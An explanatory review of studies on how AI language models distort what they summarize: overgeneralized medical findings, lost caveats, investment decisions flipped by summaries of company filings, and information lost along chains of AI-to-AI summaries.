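Six of the ten models broadened conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts' authors had; GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not. Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3 as 39 times more likely than the authors to generalize, but this is a ratio of odds (the number of texts with a generalized conclusion divided by the number without). With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 generalized about four and a half times as often as the authors (89 versus 20).

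The effect appeared mainly in medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained generalized conclusions, so the models had little room to increase the number. GPT-4 Turbo generalized in 91 of its summaries. Leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results, so the study partly measured whether a model keeps to that convention.

Tense also mattered more than one would expect from the three-part definition. For the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equaled the number that switched from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. A model that changed only "reduced" to "reduces" could score as badly as one that also deleted the patients' age and the length of the trial. Many summaries did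 lose such details, however, and shifts to generics were the most common change. With the simple prompt, 51 of GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries contained such a shift.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full papers with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the papers. The odds that a summary would generalize more than its paper were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts, with ratios ranging from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, and the experts were probably more careful than most people who summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

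### Asking for accuracy

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the effect may resemble the way people told not to think of a pink elephant keep thinking of one, but they note that nobody has tested this in language models.

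A simpler reason the instruction failed to help may be that it did not mention scope. A sentence such as "coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats" contains no obvious inaccuracy, so a model could follow the instruction as most people would understand it and still broaden the claim. That would not explain why the results got worse. The study also tried only one wording. Rollwage, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

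### Why models broaden claims

Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations for why the newer models did poorly in their test. Further training may have disrupted skills the models already had, or the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable statements, which models then learn to produce. The second explanation fits the evidence that reward models penalize hedged answers. Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a "research preview", generalized less than most of its contemporaries. This is weak support, because it is only one model and the label doesn't indicate how much training with raters it had received. The explanation also has to account for Claude's results, since Anthropic trains its models on preferences too.

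Scientists often generalize beyond their evidence, and models may have learned the habit from them. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics, which are generalizations without quantifiers such as "some" or "most". The results raise the possibility that models find generics too credible and so use them too readily.

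### When a broader sentence is not an error

Doctors read about a trial because they want to treat patients who were not in it, so a summary that never generalized would be of little use. Peters and Chin-Yee write that generalizing is an essential part of science when the evidence supports it, and that members of the public want to know what results mean for them now. They counted the summaries' departures from the original text without checking whether the broader claims were justified.

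News coverage and publicity sometimes missed this distinction. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the difference between Llama 3.3's 93 generalized summaries and the authors' 20, and some of the extra generalizations may well be true. The psychologist Matt Grawitch makes a similar point in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, where he calls the study careful but notes that its definition of overgeneralization is very specific.

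The objection is right about many individual sentences, but it matters less for warnings. A reader who sees "among adults with obesity" or "through 26 weeks" can judge whether a finding covers a pregnant patient or ten years of treatment. If a summary leaves those words out, the reader loses the chance to make that judgment and has no way of knowing it. *Generics in science communication* warns that even when a finding is robust, a generic can hide variation between people. For example, a drug that is safe for nearly everyone may still be dangerous for a small group.

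### Whether newer models still do it

All ten models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the exact test on models from late 2025 or 2026. Two similar studies from 2026 support the general result, finding that current models still often state findings more strongly than their sources do. However, the 73% figure cannot be applied to current models, and the claim that newer models are worse does not clearly hold.

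Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how certain a text sounds, but did not look at tense or generics. In one example, a radiologist listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray. A small model's paraphrase said the disease was the cause, which would remove a doctor's reason to consider the alternatives.

Models rewrote single sentences, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. The table shows the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

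| Model | News version of a scientific finding: more certain | Less certain | Paraphrase of an X-ray report: more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 made scientific findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, so the bias towards certainty is not universal. In the X-ray reports, where a warning is more likely to appear, all three models mostly erred towards certainty. Larger Claude and Gemini models distorted the news versions less often than smaller ones did, but this was not true of GPT models.

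These results come from rewritten sentences, but a summary also has to leave things out. On whole abstracts, Belem and colleagues tested only five smaller models, using 500 abstracts. All five raised the certainty of findings at least three times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it 21% of the time and lowered it about 2% of the time. The judging method calls for some caution because people agreed only weakly with each other about which sentence sounded more certain, and Belem and colleagues have not fully validated the method for longer texts.

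*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested systems that search for sources and write long reports with citations. "Smoothing" means drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. One program collected evidence for each conclusion from the cited documents, another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it, and a model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one set of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower.

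These results conflict with some earlier advice. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science, but Claude Opus 5.5 smoothed conclusions nearly twice as often as GPT Sol 5.6. They also recommended setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each word, to 0. In their test, lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. In Belem and colleagues' test, a temperature of 0 increased distortion, mostly towards more certainty. The tests used different measures, so both results could be correct, but users can't rely on a temperature of 0 to prevent distortion.

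Prompts work better when they name what the model should preserve. Belem and colleagues reduced the share of distorted news versions from 64% to 42% by adding three instructions, including one to keep the original level of certainty. The remaining errors went about equally in both directions. A prompt for summarizing company filings has also helped models keep caveats. Singha Roy and colleagues got the largest improvement by combining calibration instructions with the full text of the cited documents. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6. Neither the instructions nor the documents helped nearly as much alone.

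Tests of overall quality can miss claims that are too broad. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, had specialists grade summaries without knowing who wrote them. The specialists most often preferred the expert-written summaries, but the scores they gave these and Claude Sonnet's did not differ significantly. The grading scheme deducted points for invented or misinterpreted content but had no separate item for overly broad claims. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports the finding in its title for newer models, including GPT-5.1, tested on 300-word summaries of a medical consensus about knee rehabilitation.

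### Ten words or two hundred

A very short summary has to broaden some findings, because a ten-word sentence has no room for the dose, the patients and the length of the trial. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* describes a way to measure which information is dropped first. For each type of document, a model wrote questions that documents of that type usually answer, such as who took part in a trial. Another model answered each question from the source and split the answer into atomic facts. A program then checked which of those facts each summary supported. If an answer contained five facts and the summary supported two, the summary scored 0.4 on that question.

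The models mostly left a trial's design and statistical results out of their shortest summaries, although physicians considered the statistics essential. Readers use these details to judge how far to trust a finding, so a short summary can include a claim but omit reasons to doubt it.

Even with more space, the summaries left out relevant facts. The trial abstracts averaged 290 words, so a 200-word summary was about two-thirds as long. At that length, GPT-4o's summaries scored 0.81 on average and Llama 3.1's scored 0.71, which means they lost about a fifth of the relevant facts or more. Belem and colleagues compared outputs of similar length and found that shortening did not fully account for the added certainty.

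The models also gave more weight than experts did to the broader context of astrophysics studies. Their summaries implied an importance of 4.6 out of 5, while experts rated it 2.4 because other experts would already know it. Experts also disagreed with each other, especially in astrophysics, where the correlation between their ratings averaged 0.16, compared with 0.46 for clinical trials.

When researchers asked GPT-4o directly to rate the questions, its ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts', compared with 0.25 for the priorities in its summaries. A user might therefore get a better summary by first asking for a list of the most important points and then requiring the summary to include them, although the study did not test this.

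The summaries kept adverse effects fairly consistently, which is encouraging for warnings, but the score gives every fact equal weight. If a trial reported nausea, headaches, tiredness, a rash and one seizure, a summary that omitted only the seizure would score 0.8 on that question, even though the seizure is the only effect that might change a doctor's decision.

### Caveats that the model never reads

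In tests on long documents, models handled content in the middle less well, but researchers disagreed about content at the end. So there is no good evidence that a model reading a whole paper is more likely to drop a caveat simply because it comes late. Many systems never read the later parts of a paper at all, which is a more basic problem.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious of the three. In the humanities and social sciences journals, the sections were similar. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and did not check the ratings against human readers' judgments. Still, a system without access to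 a paywalled article may have only the abstract, and even an accurate summary of it would miss some of the caution in the full text.

AI systems can also cite documents without opening them. In Singha Roy and colleagues' test, GPT Luna 5.6 worked mostly from search snippets of about 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. It opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. If the dam report were among the sources, such a system could cite it without reaching page 27. Readers would have little reason to suspect this, because they usually assume that a writer has read the sources cited.

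### Lost caution and lost hesitation

Counting hedges can exaggerate how much caution a summary has lost, particularly when the source is speech. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which contained false or misleading claims. They separated conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of" and "I wonder", from formal ones, such as "probably" and "in some cases".

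In summaries by Qwen2, a small model from 2024, conversational hedges fell from more than four per 100 words to about one, while formal hedges became slightly more frequent. Words expressing certainty and words expressing doubt both became less common, so the summaries were not simply more assertive. Much of what disappeared was ordinary spoken hesitation. A doctor who says "it's, kind of, probably the liver" expresses about as much doubt as one who writes "it is probably the liver".

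Hesitation can still be useful evidence about a speaker. Wake and colleagues gave another model either the full transcript or the summary of each video and asked whether the video was medically sound. The model wrongly accepted one of the 64 misleading videos when given the full transcripts and 32 when given the summaries. The summaries had also lost emotional language and gained institutional and technical terms, which may have made poor advice sound more authoritative. However, the model rejected nearly everything when given the full transcripts, including six of the ten sound videos, compared with only two of the ten when given the summaries.

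Copying sentences word for word avoided the change in tone but lost more of the substance. When Wake and colleagues had a model extract the medically relevant sentences, neither kind of hedge changed significantly, but in a check of eight videos the model found only 23% of those sentences.

A summary can also include a hedge while omitting the limits on a claim. In the aspirin example, Llama 3.3 added the words "the study suggests" to the abstract's unhedged sentence but dropped the 90-day limit and the restriction to patients with osteoarthritis. Counting hedges would make the model's sentence seem more cautious than the abstract's.

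## AI summaries of company filings and the decisions they change

Some researchers test whether a summary changes what its reader decides, because counting hedges can mislead. If an investor would sell a company's shares after reading its full quarterly report but buy them after reading a summary, the summary has failed, even if every sentence in it is true. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, applied this test to 597 documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms. The documents were 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present the results and take questions from analysts.

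A language model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as investors. They read either the source or the summary, with instructions to use no other information about the company, and gave probabilities for three outcomes in the next quarter: the shares would lose more than 5% ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull"), or do anything in between ("neutral"). The researchers ran each model three times on each text and averaged the answers.

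### Measuring a changed decision

Lee and colleagues treated the most probable outcome as the model's decision. A decision flip occurs when the decision after reading the summary differs from the decision after reading the source. Let p be the probabilities from the source and q the probabilities from the summary. For N documents,

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[top(qᵢ) ≠ top(pᵢ)],

where "top" picks the most probable outcome, and the bracket counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not the decision changed:

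d = ½ Σᵥ |q(v) − p(v)|,

summed over the three outcomes v. It runs from 0 (no change) to 1.

Harwick Pumps, an invented company, reports in its filing that sales rose by 12%, mostly because of one large order that the customer won't repeat. The filing also warns that a big loan is due soon. Summary A leaves out the reason for the rise, and Summary B leaves out the loan.

| Text | Bear | Neutral | Bull | Distance from the filing | Flip |
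|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full filing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Summary A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | ½ (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 0.30 | Yes |
| Summary B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | ½ (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.15 | No |

If Harwick were one of ten companies and the other nine decisions stayed the same, the flip rate would be 10% for Summary A and 0% for Summary B. Yet Summary B lowered the estimated chance of a sharp fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20.

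### How often the decision changed

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so some decisions would flip without any summary. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the models reread the source, and the decision changed for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of earnings calls. After a plain summary by GPT-5.4-mini, it changed for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. The average distance for filings also rose from 0.050 to 0.153. In a smaller test with longer summaries of up to 40 bullets, the probabilities moved less, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading baseline.

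Of the four summarizing models tested, some tended to push decisions towards bear and others towards bull. Any two of them led to the same decision on only about three-quarters of the documents. An investor who switches summarizers could therefore change their mind about a company that has reported nothing new.

To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers used a model to split each filing into atomic facts and sort them into three groups. A headline fact carries the main signal for an investor, such as Harwick's 12% rise in sales. A context fact changes how a reader should interpret a headline, such as the single order behind that rise. The rest was boilerplate. Context facts made up 25% of the source filings but only 9% of the plain summaries. On those figures, a context fact was about 30% as likely to reach the summary as any other fact:

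(0.09 / 0.25) ÷ (0.91 / 0.75) ≈ 0.30.

Earnings calls were shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

Lee and colleagues then took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added the missing context facts to the end, and had the models read them again. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16 to 19%. For calls, the context facts restored it in 33% of cases and the other facts in 19 to 27%.

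This is good evidence that missing qualifiers caused some of the flips, but probably not most of them, since 63% of the flipped decisions on filings stayed flipped. The comparison also favours context facts. The sorting instructions asked whether removing a fact would change how the decision model read a headline, so the context group was likely to contain influential facts. No matching test restored only the missing headline facts, and restoring those might have worked just as well.

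### Asking for the qualifiers

The simplest remedy was a different prompt. The plain prompt asked for the 20 "most material facts", with exactly one fact or figure in each bullet. The new one asked for 20 points relevant to the decision, in about 250 words. It told the model to keep the comparison that gives each number its meaning, the managers' own framing where it mattered, and any caveat or risk that would materially change the interpretation. The flip rate fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls, though the drop for calls could be due to chance.

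This improvement may be partly due to a poor starting point. Under the one-fact rule, a model needed a second bullet to give the reason for Harwick's sales growth. An ordinary request for a summary has no such rule and might cause fewer flips than the plain prompt did.

The new prompt also told the summarizer that another model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from its bullets, and asked it to preserve the judgment that the source supported. Describing the reader's decision may have helped as much as requesting qualifiers. Users can often do this too. For example, the official in the dam example could say that the decision is whether to repair the spillway gate.

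One line of the prompt told the model to avoid facts that were "vivid but unlikely to affect the investment judgment". This is worrying for tail risks, because a warning about a remote disaster could easily fit that description.

### Comparing rival summaries

Lee and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, in which an AI agent (a model that can use search tools) chooses between two summaries:

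1. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarize the document, using the prompt that asks for qualifiers.
2. The agent looks for claims and omissions on which the two summaries differ.
3. It searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them, making at least four such checks. It never reads the whole document.
4. It judges whether each claim goes further than the source, and whether each summary covers the important passages.
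5. It picks the summary with the lower risk of overstatement. If the two are about equal on that, it picks the one with better coverage.

The agent can't rewrite the winner. In early trials, letting it edit the text tended to damage the context that the summary had preserved.

In one example, managers at Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, said on an earnings call that the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They had also recorded losses on older helicopter and missile programmes, and warned that they could not guarantee the problems would end. GPT's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and omitted the warning. DeepSeek's summary kept both the warning and the uncertainty about Golden Dome, and the agent chose it. Gemini's decision was neutral after the full call and after DeepSeek's summary,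 but bullish after GPT's.

The table compares the methods. The costs are totals for the 300 filings.

| Method | Flips, filings | Flips, calls | Cost, filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the source | 7.0% | 5.7% | – |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | $6.69 |
| Document summarized in chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% | $6.03 |
| Prompt asking for qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% | $8.06 |
| Two models' plain summaries merged | 25.6% | 21.7% | $9.76 |
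| Agent choosing between two summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% | $9.07 |

Software that shortens a text by deleting its least informative words did much worse, with flip rates of 41 to 60%.

The agent had the lowest flip rates and cost about three cents a filing, compared with just over two cents for a plain summary. But its advantage over the better prompt alone was not statistically significant. The researchers also compared the agent's choices with random choices between the same two summaries. With Gemini as the reader, the agent did better by 3.7 percentage points on calls, which was significant, and by 2.0 points on filings, which was not. Most of the gain on filings therefore came from the prompt. Even with the agent, the flip rate for filings was nearly three times the rereading baseline.

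The agent can also easily miss a warning that both summaries omit, because it mainly checks the points on which they disagree. Both summarizers follow the same prompt, so they may well leave out the same things, as the AI drafts and the physicians did in the Seoul emergency department. If neither summary had mentioned Lockheed's older programmes, the agent would have had little reason to search for them.

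### When the full source is a poor guide

The flip rate treats the decision from the full source as correct, but one of Lee and colleagues' own results suggests that some flips may be improvements. They tried their system in a commercial product that forecasts share returns, and measured how well its ranking of companies matched the actual returns in the next quarter. Forecasts from the agent's chosen summaries scored 8.3% higher than forecasts from the original documents and 23.8% higher than forecasts from plain summaries. The paper gives only these relative changes, so the practical size of the gain is unclear.

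A warning in a long document may also fail to affect a model's judgment, even though the model can find it when asked. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote a paragraph for each of 12 US companies about a specific financial risk, such as how close the company was to breaking the terms of a loan. They put each paragraph into a condensed filing and compared a model's judgment with its judgment when neutral text replaced the paragraph. Then they surrounded the filing with unrelated accounting and legal prose.

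In a document of 2,000 tokens, the risk paragraph raised a small open model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. At 128,000 tokens, the effect was 0.4 points, no larger than that of an irrelevant paragraph. Nothing about the companies had changed, and the model could still state the facts of the risk correctly for all 12 when asked directly.

Liu and Liu found a similar decline in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two models that stood in for investors in the flip test. At 128,000 tokens, the warning had about 18% of its original influence on the recommendation. The model also became worse at finding the warning, and found it for seven of 12 companies.

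This could reverse the meaning of a flip. Suppose a model overlooks Harwick's loan in the full filing. A summary that also omits the loan preserves the decision and scores well, while one that puts the loan in the first bullet may change the decision and score badly. The problem was probably smaller in the flip test, because its filings were much shorter than 128,000 tokens. More capable models were also less affected. The largest open model that Liu and Liu tested still responded clearly to the warning at full length.

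### Qualifiers and tail risks

Most context facts are not warnings. Lee and colleagues listed eight kinds, including comparisons with last year, causes and timing, and only one was specifically about risk. A serious risk could also count as a headline. When extracting facts, the model was instructed to skip standard disclaimers about the future, where companies mention many remote dangers. The study also did not use the separate risk factors section, where US companies list further dangers.

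Liu and Liu's experiment comes closer because it followed one risk paragraph through the process. When the small model first took general notes on a filing and then decided from the notes alone, the warning had no influence on the decision. It was missing from the notes in all 24 tests with the shortest documents and in 21 of 24 with the longest. The model instead listed revenue, expenses and cash until it reached the length limit, often mid-sentence. The notes on complete real filings omitted the inserted warning for all 12 companies. A stronger model with a higher length limit might do better, but even the 2,000-token documents were short enough to process in one piece.

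The small model also responded less to a risk's severity in longer documents. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to nearly ruinous. In short documents, the model's probability of selling differed by 23 percentage points between the mildest and worst versions. In the longest documents, the gap was only 4 points, although the model still put 79% of pairs in the right order. Qwen3.8-Max, a current commercial model, kept 88% of its gap between the mildest and worst versions.

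The researchers restored the warning's influence by having the model first answer a question about the particular risk, then placing that answer just before the request for a decision, with the filing still available. At 128,000 tokens, the warning then moved the small model's judgment by 8.5 points. Repeating the original paragraph in the same place had little effect. In a separate test, giving Qwen3.8-Max more time to reason did not help at that length. The question method requires someone to know which risk to ask about. A standing question about what could ruin the company, similar to the contingency heading in a hospital handoff, would avoid that problem, but the experiment did not include one.

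These risks were specific and often close at hand. The flip test could hardly have detected the omission of a remote one. Suppose Harwick's only factory stands below the dam with a 1-in-200 chance of overtopping each year, and a flood would bankrupt the company. The chance in any one quarter is about 1 in 800. Learning about the dam would raise a perfectly rational reader's probability of "bear" by at most 0.00125, so leaving it out of a summary would change the probabilities by no more than that. Rereading the same filing changed them by 0.050 on average, 40 times as much. With only three outcomes, the test also counts bankruptcy and a 6% fall in the share price as the same result.

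### What summaries do to people's decisions

The investors in both studies were models, and people may react differently. The clearest test on people concerns shopping, and appears in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). The earlier version had models summarize Amazon reviews and news interviews, and used another model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The published version added the experiment with human readers, covered more models, and reported that the label changed between source and summary in 26.42% of cases.

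In that experiment, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading the original. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is about 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%. The amount people would pay rose by 4.5%.

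For the experiment in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the researchers told peer reviewers that they had deliberately chosen summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore shows the effect of such a distortion when it occurs, not the effect of a typical summary. In the paper's earlier version, each of the four models made this kind of change for only about 4% of Amazon reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral. One peer reviewer also objected that the study did not compare AI summaries with human-written ones.

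A summary isn't always wrong when its sentiment label differs from the original's. In an example from Alessa and colleagues, the owner of a tablet computer praises it at length, complains about the storage and finally decides to return it. The labelling model classed the review as neutral and GPT-3.5's summary as negative. A shopper might reasonably think the negative label better matches the owner's conclusion.

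Even at 4%, a very large number of summaries would mislead many shoppers, and the experiment shows that people don't automatically correct for a distorted summary. Alessa says in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* that the impact could be "much more extreme" when more is at stake. That is possible, but people making an important decision might also read the original.

There is less evidence about investors. In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), five finance professionals and eight students decided whether to increase or reduce a shareholding, first after reading a neutral summary of an earnings call and then after reading an analysis that argued for a position. GPT-4's analyses swayed both groups. The sample was tiny, and the result concerns persuasion more than summarization because the analyses were meant to take sides.

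A field experiment shows that summaries can also direct investors' attention. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports that investors who received an AI summary of a company's annual report during a conference call asked 46% more questions than investors in comparison companies. More of the questions came from less experienced investors, which is a benefit, but the questions also followed the topics in the summaries more closely. If a summary left out Harwick's loan, fewer people might ask about it, although the experiment did not test omissions.

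Some summaries help people make better decisions. Kim and colleagues randomly gave people either a raw transcript of an earnings call or one of two AI summaries, written for experts or for non-experts, according to the trial's registration, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions*. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* reports that, compared with the transcripts, summaries matched to the reader's expertise improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the others. A flip test would count some of those better forecasts as failures because they differed from what readers of the full source concluded. But earnings in most years depend on ordinary business, so a reader could forecast them well without learning about a rare risk, such as the factory's location below a dam.

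## Summaries passed from one AI system to another

Most of the tests so far gave a language model a document or recording that came from people, but increasingly a model's source is another model's summary. In a hospital, an ambient scribe could write a note about a consultation, a chart-review tool could condense that note along with many others, and a third program could use the result to draft a discharge summary. If the scribe leaves out a surgeon's warning, the later programs can't restore it unless they go back to the recording.

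Small losses can add up along a chain of summaries. If each system kept a given warning 90% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of surviving n steps would be 0.9ⁿ, or 59% after five. In experiments, the loss is less steady. Much of it comes in the first few steps, and whatever remains tends to last.

### A hundred steps with one instruction

Researchers study these losses with transmission chains, the method behind the experiment on successive nursing handovers. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, replaced the people in the chain with copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy saw only the previous copy's text and an instruction to share "the important parts of this information" with the next AI agent. They write a step as

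sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ | C),

where sₜ is the text after t steps, C is the instruction and T is the model, which draws one of many possible outputs at random. The next text depends only on the current one, so a lost detail can return only if the model happens to guess it. Each chain ran for 100 steps, and the researchers ran 100 chains for each text. One more copy then rewrote the result for a human reader.

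Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 pieces of information in the first text, an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, 8.8 of them were left at the end, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The last rewriting, for a human reader, restored almost nothing.

| Type of information | Still present after 100 steps | Steps until half was lost |
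|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | More than 100 |
| Organization, sums of money, quantities | About half or more | More than 100 |
| People's names, dates, vote count | 25–50% | 7–57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations, claims, hedges | Under 25% | 1–3 |

Hedges and claims disappeared fastest, with half gone after a single step, but this result is based on only the two hedges and three claims in the article.

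One of the final texts shows how a warning can change along the way. In the article, a councilman who had voted against the renovation called its timeline unrealistic and its budget "likely to increase", citing a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. In the final text, the renovation faces "a high probability of schedule delays" and possible overruns of up to 40%. The councilman is no longer mentioned, so his opinion reads as a general assessment, and the overrun on the old project has become the upper limit for the new one. The 2002 White Paper on Iraq also left out the names of dissenting agencies, but it weakened their views, whereas this text turned the councilman's view into the official forecast.

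The same text says that the work began in January 2024. The article had mentioned January but not the year.

### The pull toward moderate confidence

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight to test what happens to expressions of doubt. The most cautious text called the connection "speculative", while the most assertive called it a "mathematical fact". The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all scored around 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The hedged texts gained up to 1.78 points, and the assertive ones lost up to 2.60.

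When summaries use the same word for different levels of confidence, readers of a warning lose a distinction they need. Suppose one engineer is sure that a spillway gate will jam and another thinks it barely possible. If both reports end up saying that the gate "may" jam, the official responsible for the dam can't tell which engineer was sure.

The result may also help explain why models so often overstate scientific findings. Researchers tend to write cautiously, so a shift toward moderate confidence would make their findings sound more certain. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 more often made findings less certain when rewriting them as news.

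An average assertiveness score can hide changes in substance. One of the hedged texts described the effect of sweeteners on calorie intake as speculative and said that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The version shown to human readers still sounded cautious, but it presented the speculation as a finding. It began with "Recent research suggests" and said that people typically make up the saved calories later in the day. The original mentioned neither the research nor the later eating.

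### Perspectives, arguments and feelings

Much of the disagreement between views was also lost. One text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data. By the end of the chains, the summaries included an average of 0.91 of them, and the share acknowledging that every choice involved trade-offs had fallen from 100% to 59%.

The count of views probably exaggerates the loss, because a program counted a view as present only if the text contained at least two of that view's keywords. The final text shown to readers still covered usefulness, risk and trust, but it presented them as a numbered list of things to balance. It also dropped the phrase "Some observers suggest", leaving no sign that people disagreed.

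Weak arguments disappeared more often than strong ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments on each of two controversies, new apartment buildings and controversial speakers on campus. They counted an argument as strong if it readily occurs to people and seems relevant to them. When the AI systems passed on all four arguments together, the final texts contained 25% of the key terms from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. When the systems passed on each argument alone, the difference mostly disappeared. Passing the arguments on together instead of alone lowered the share of key terms that survived by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, but with only eight arguments, the difference between those losses was not statistically significant.

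A warning about a tail risk could count as either a strong or a weak argument. Physical safety was one of the strong arguments, but the environmental case for apartments counted as weak partly because it required a chain of reasoning, from dense housing to less driving to lower emissions. A warning that depends on both a large flood and a failed gate has a similar structure.

The chains also weakened strong emotion. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five social media posts about a change of job, ranging in tone from flat to ecstatic. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the two most intense posts dropped by more than 3 points each, while the others dropped by about 1.

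A separate set of posts, about a new job, expressed different emotions. After 100 steps, another model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones as disgusted. Rewriting for a human reader had barely affected the facts in the library article, but it reduced the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%. Most of the rest now read as hopeful. These posts are very different from risk reports, but the result suggests that a worried tone could last through every exchange between AI systems and then disappear when the text is rewritten for a person.

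### What readers made of the final texts

For each of the five kinds of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara had about 200 people read either the original or a version from the end of a chain. People who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the final version. The final version no longer mentioned the person who had doubted the timeline, and only 1% of its readers could name him. These readers noticed that something was missing and rated the article as less sufficient for forming an opinion.

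Readers did not have this suspicion about the sweetener texts. They rated the final version of the hedged text, which cites unspecified "recent research", as more credible than the original (4.42 versus 3.78 out of 7). They also rated its level of confidence as more appropriate (4.74 versus 3.72).

Part of the improvement may be due to style. The original hedged text was hard to read, with phrases such as "perhaps theoretically possible", and almost any rewriting would have helped. Readers also saw only one final version of each text, so these results may not apply to the other 99 chains.

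### Chains in which the threat survived

Two earlier experiments suggest that chains of AI summaries favour bad news. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 material from five older studies of people. They asked the model to shorten each story, omitting information if necessary, and then fed the result back with the same request. Each experiment had five chains, generally of three steps.

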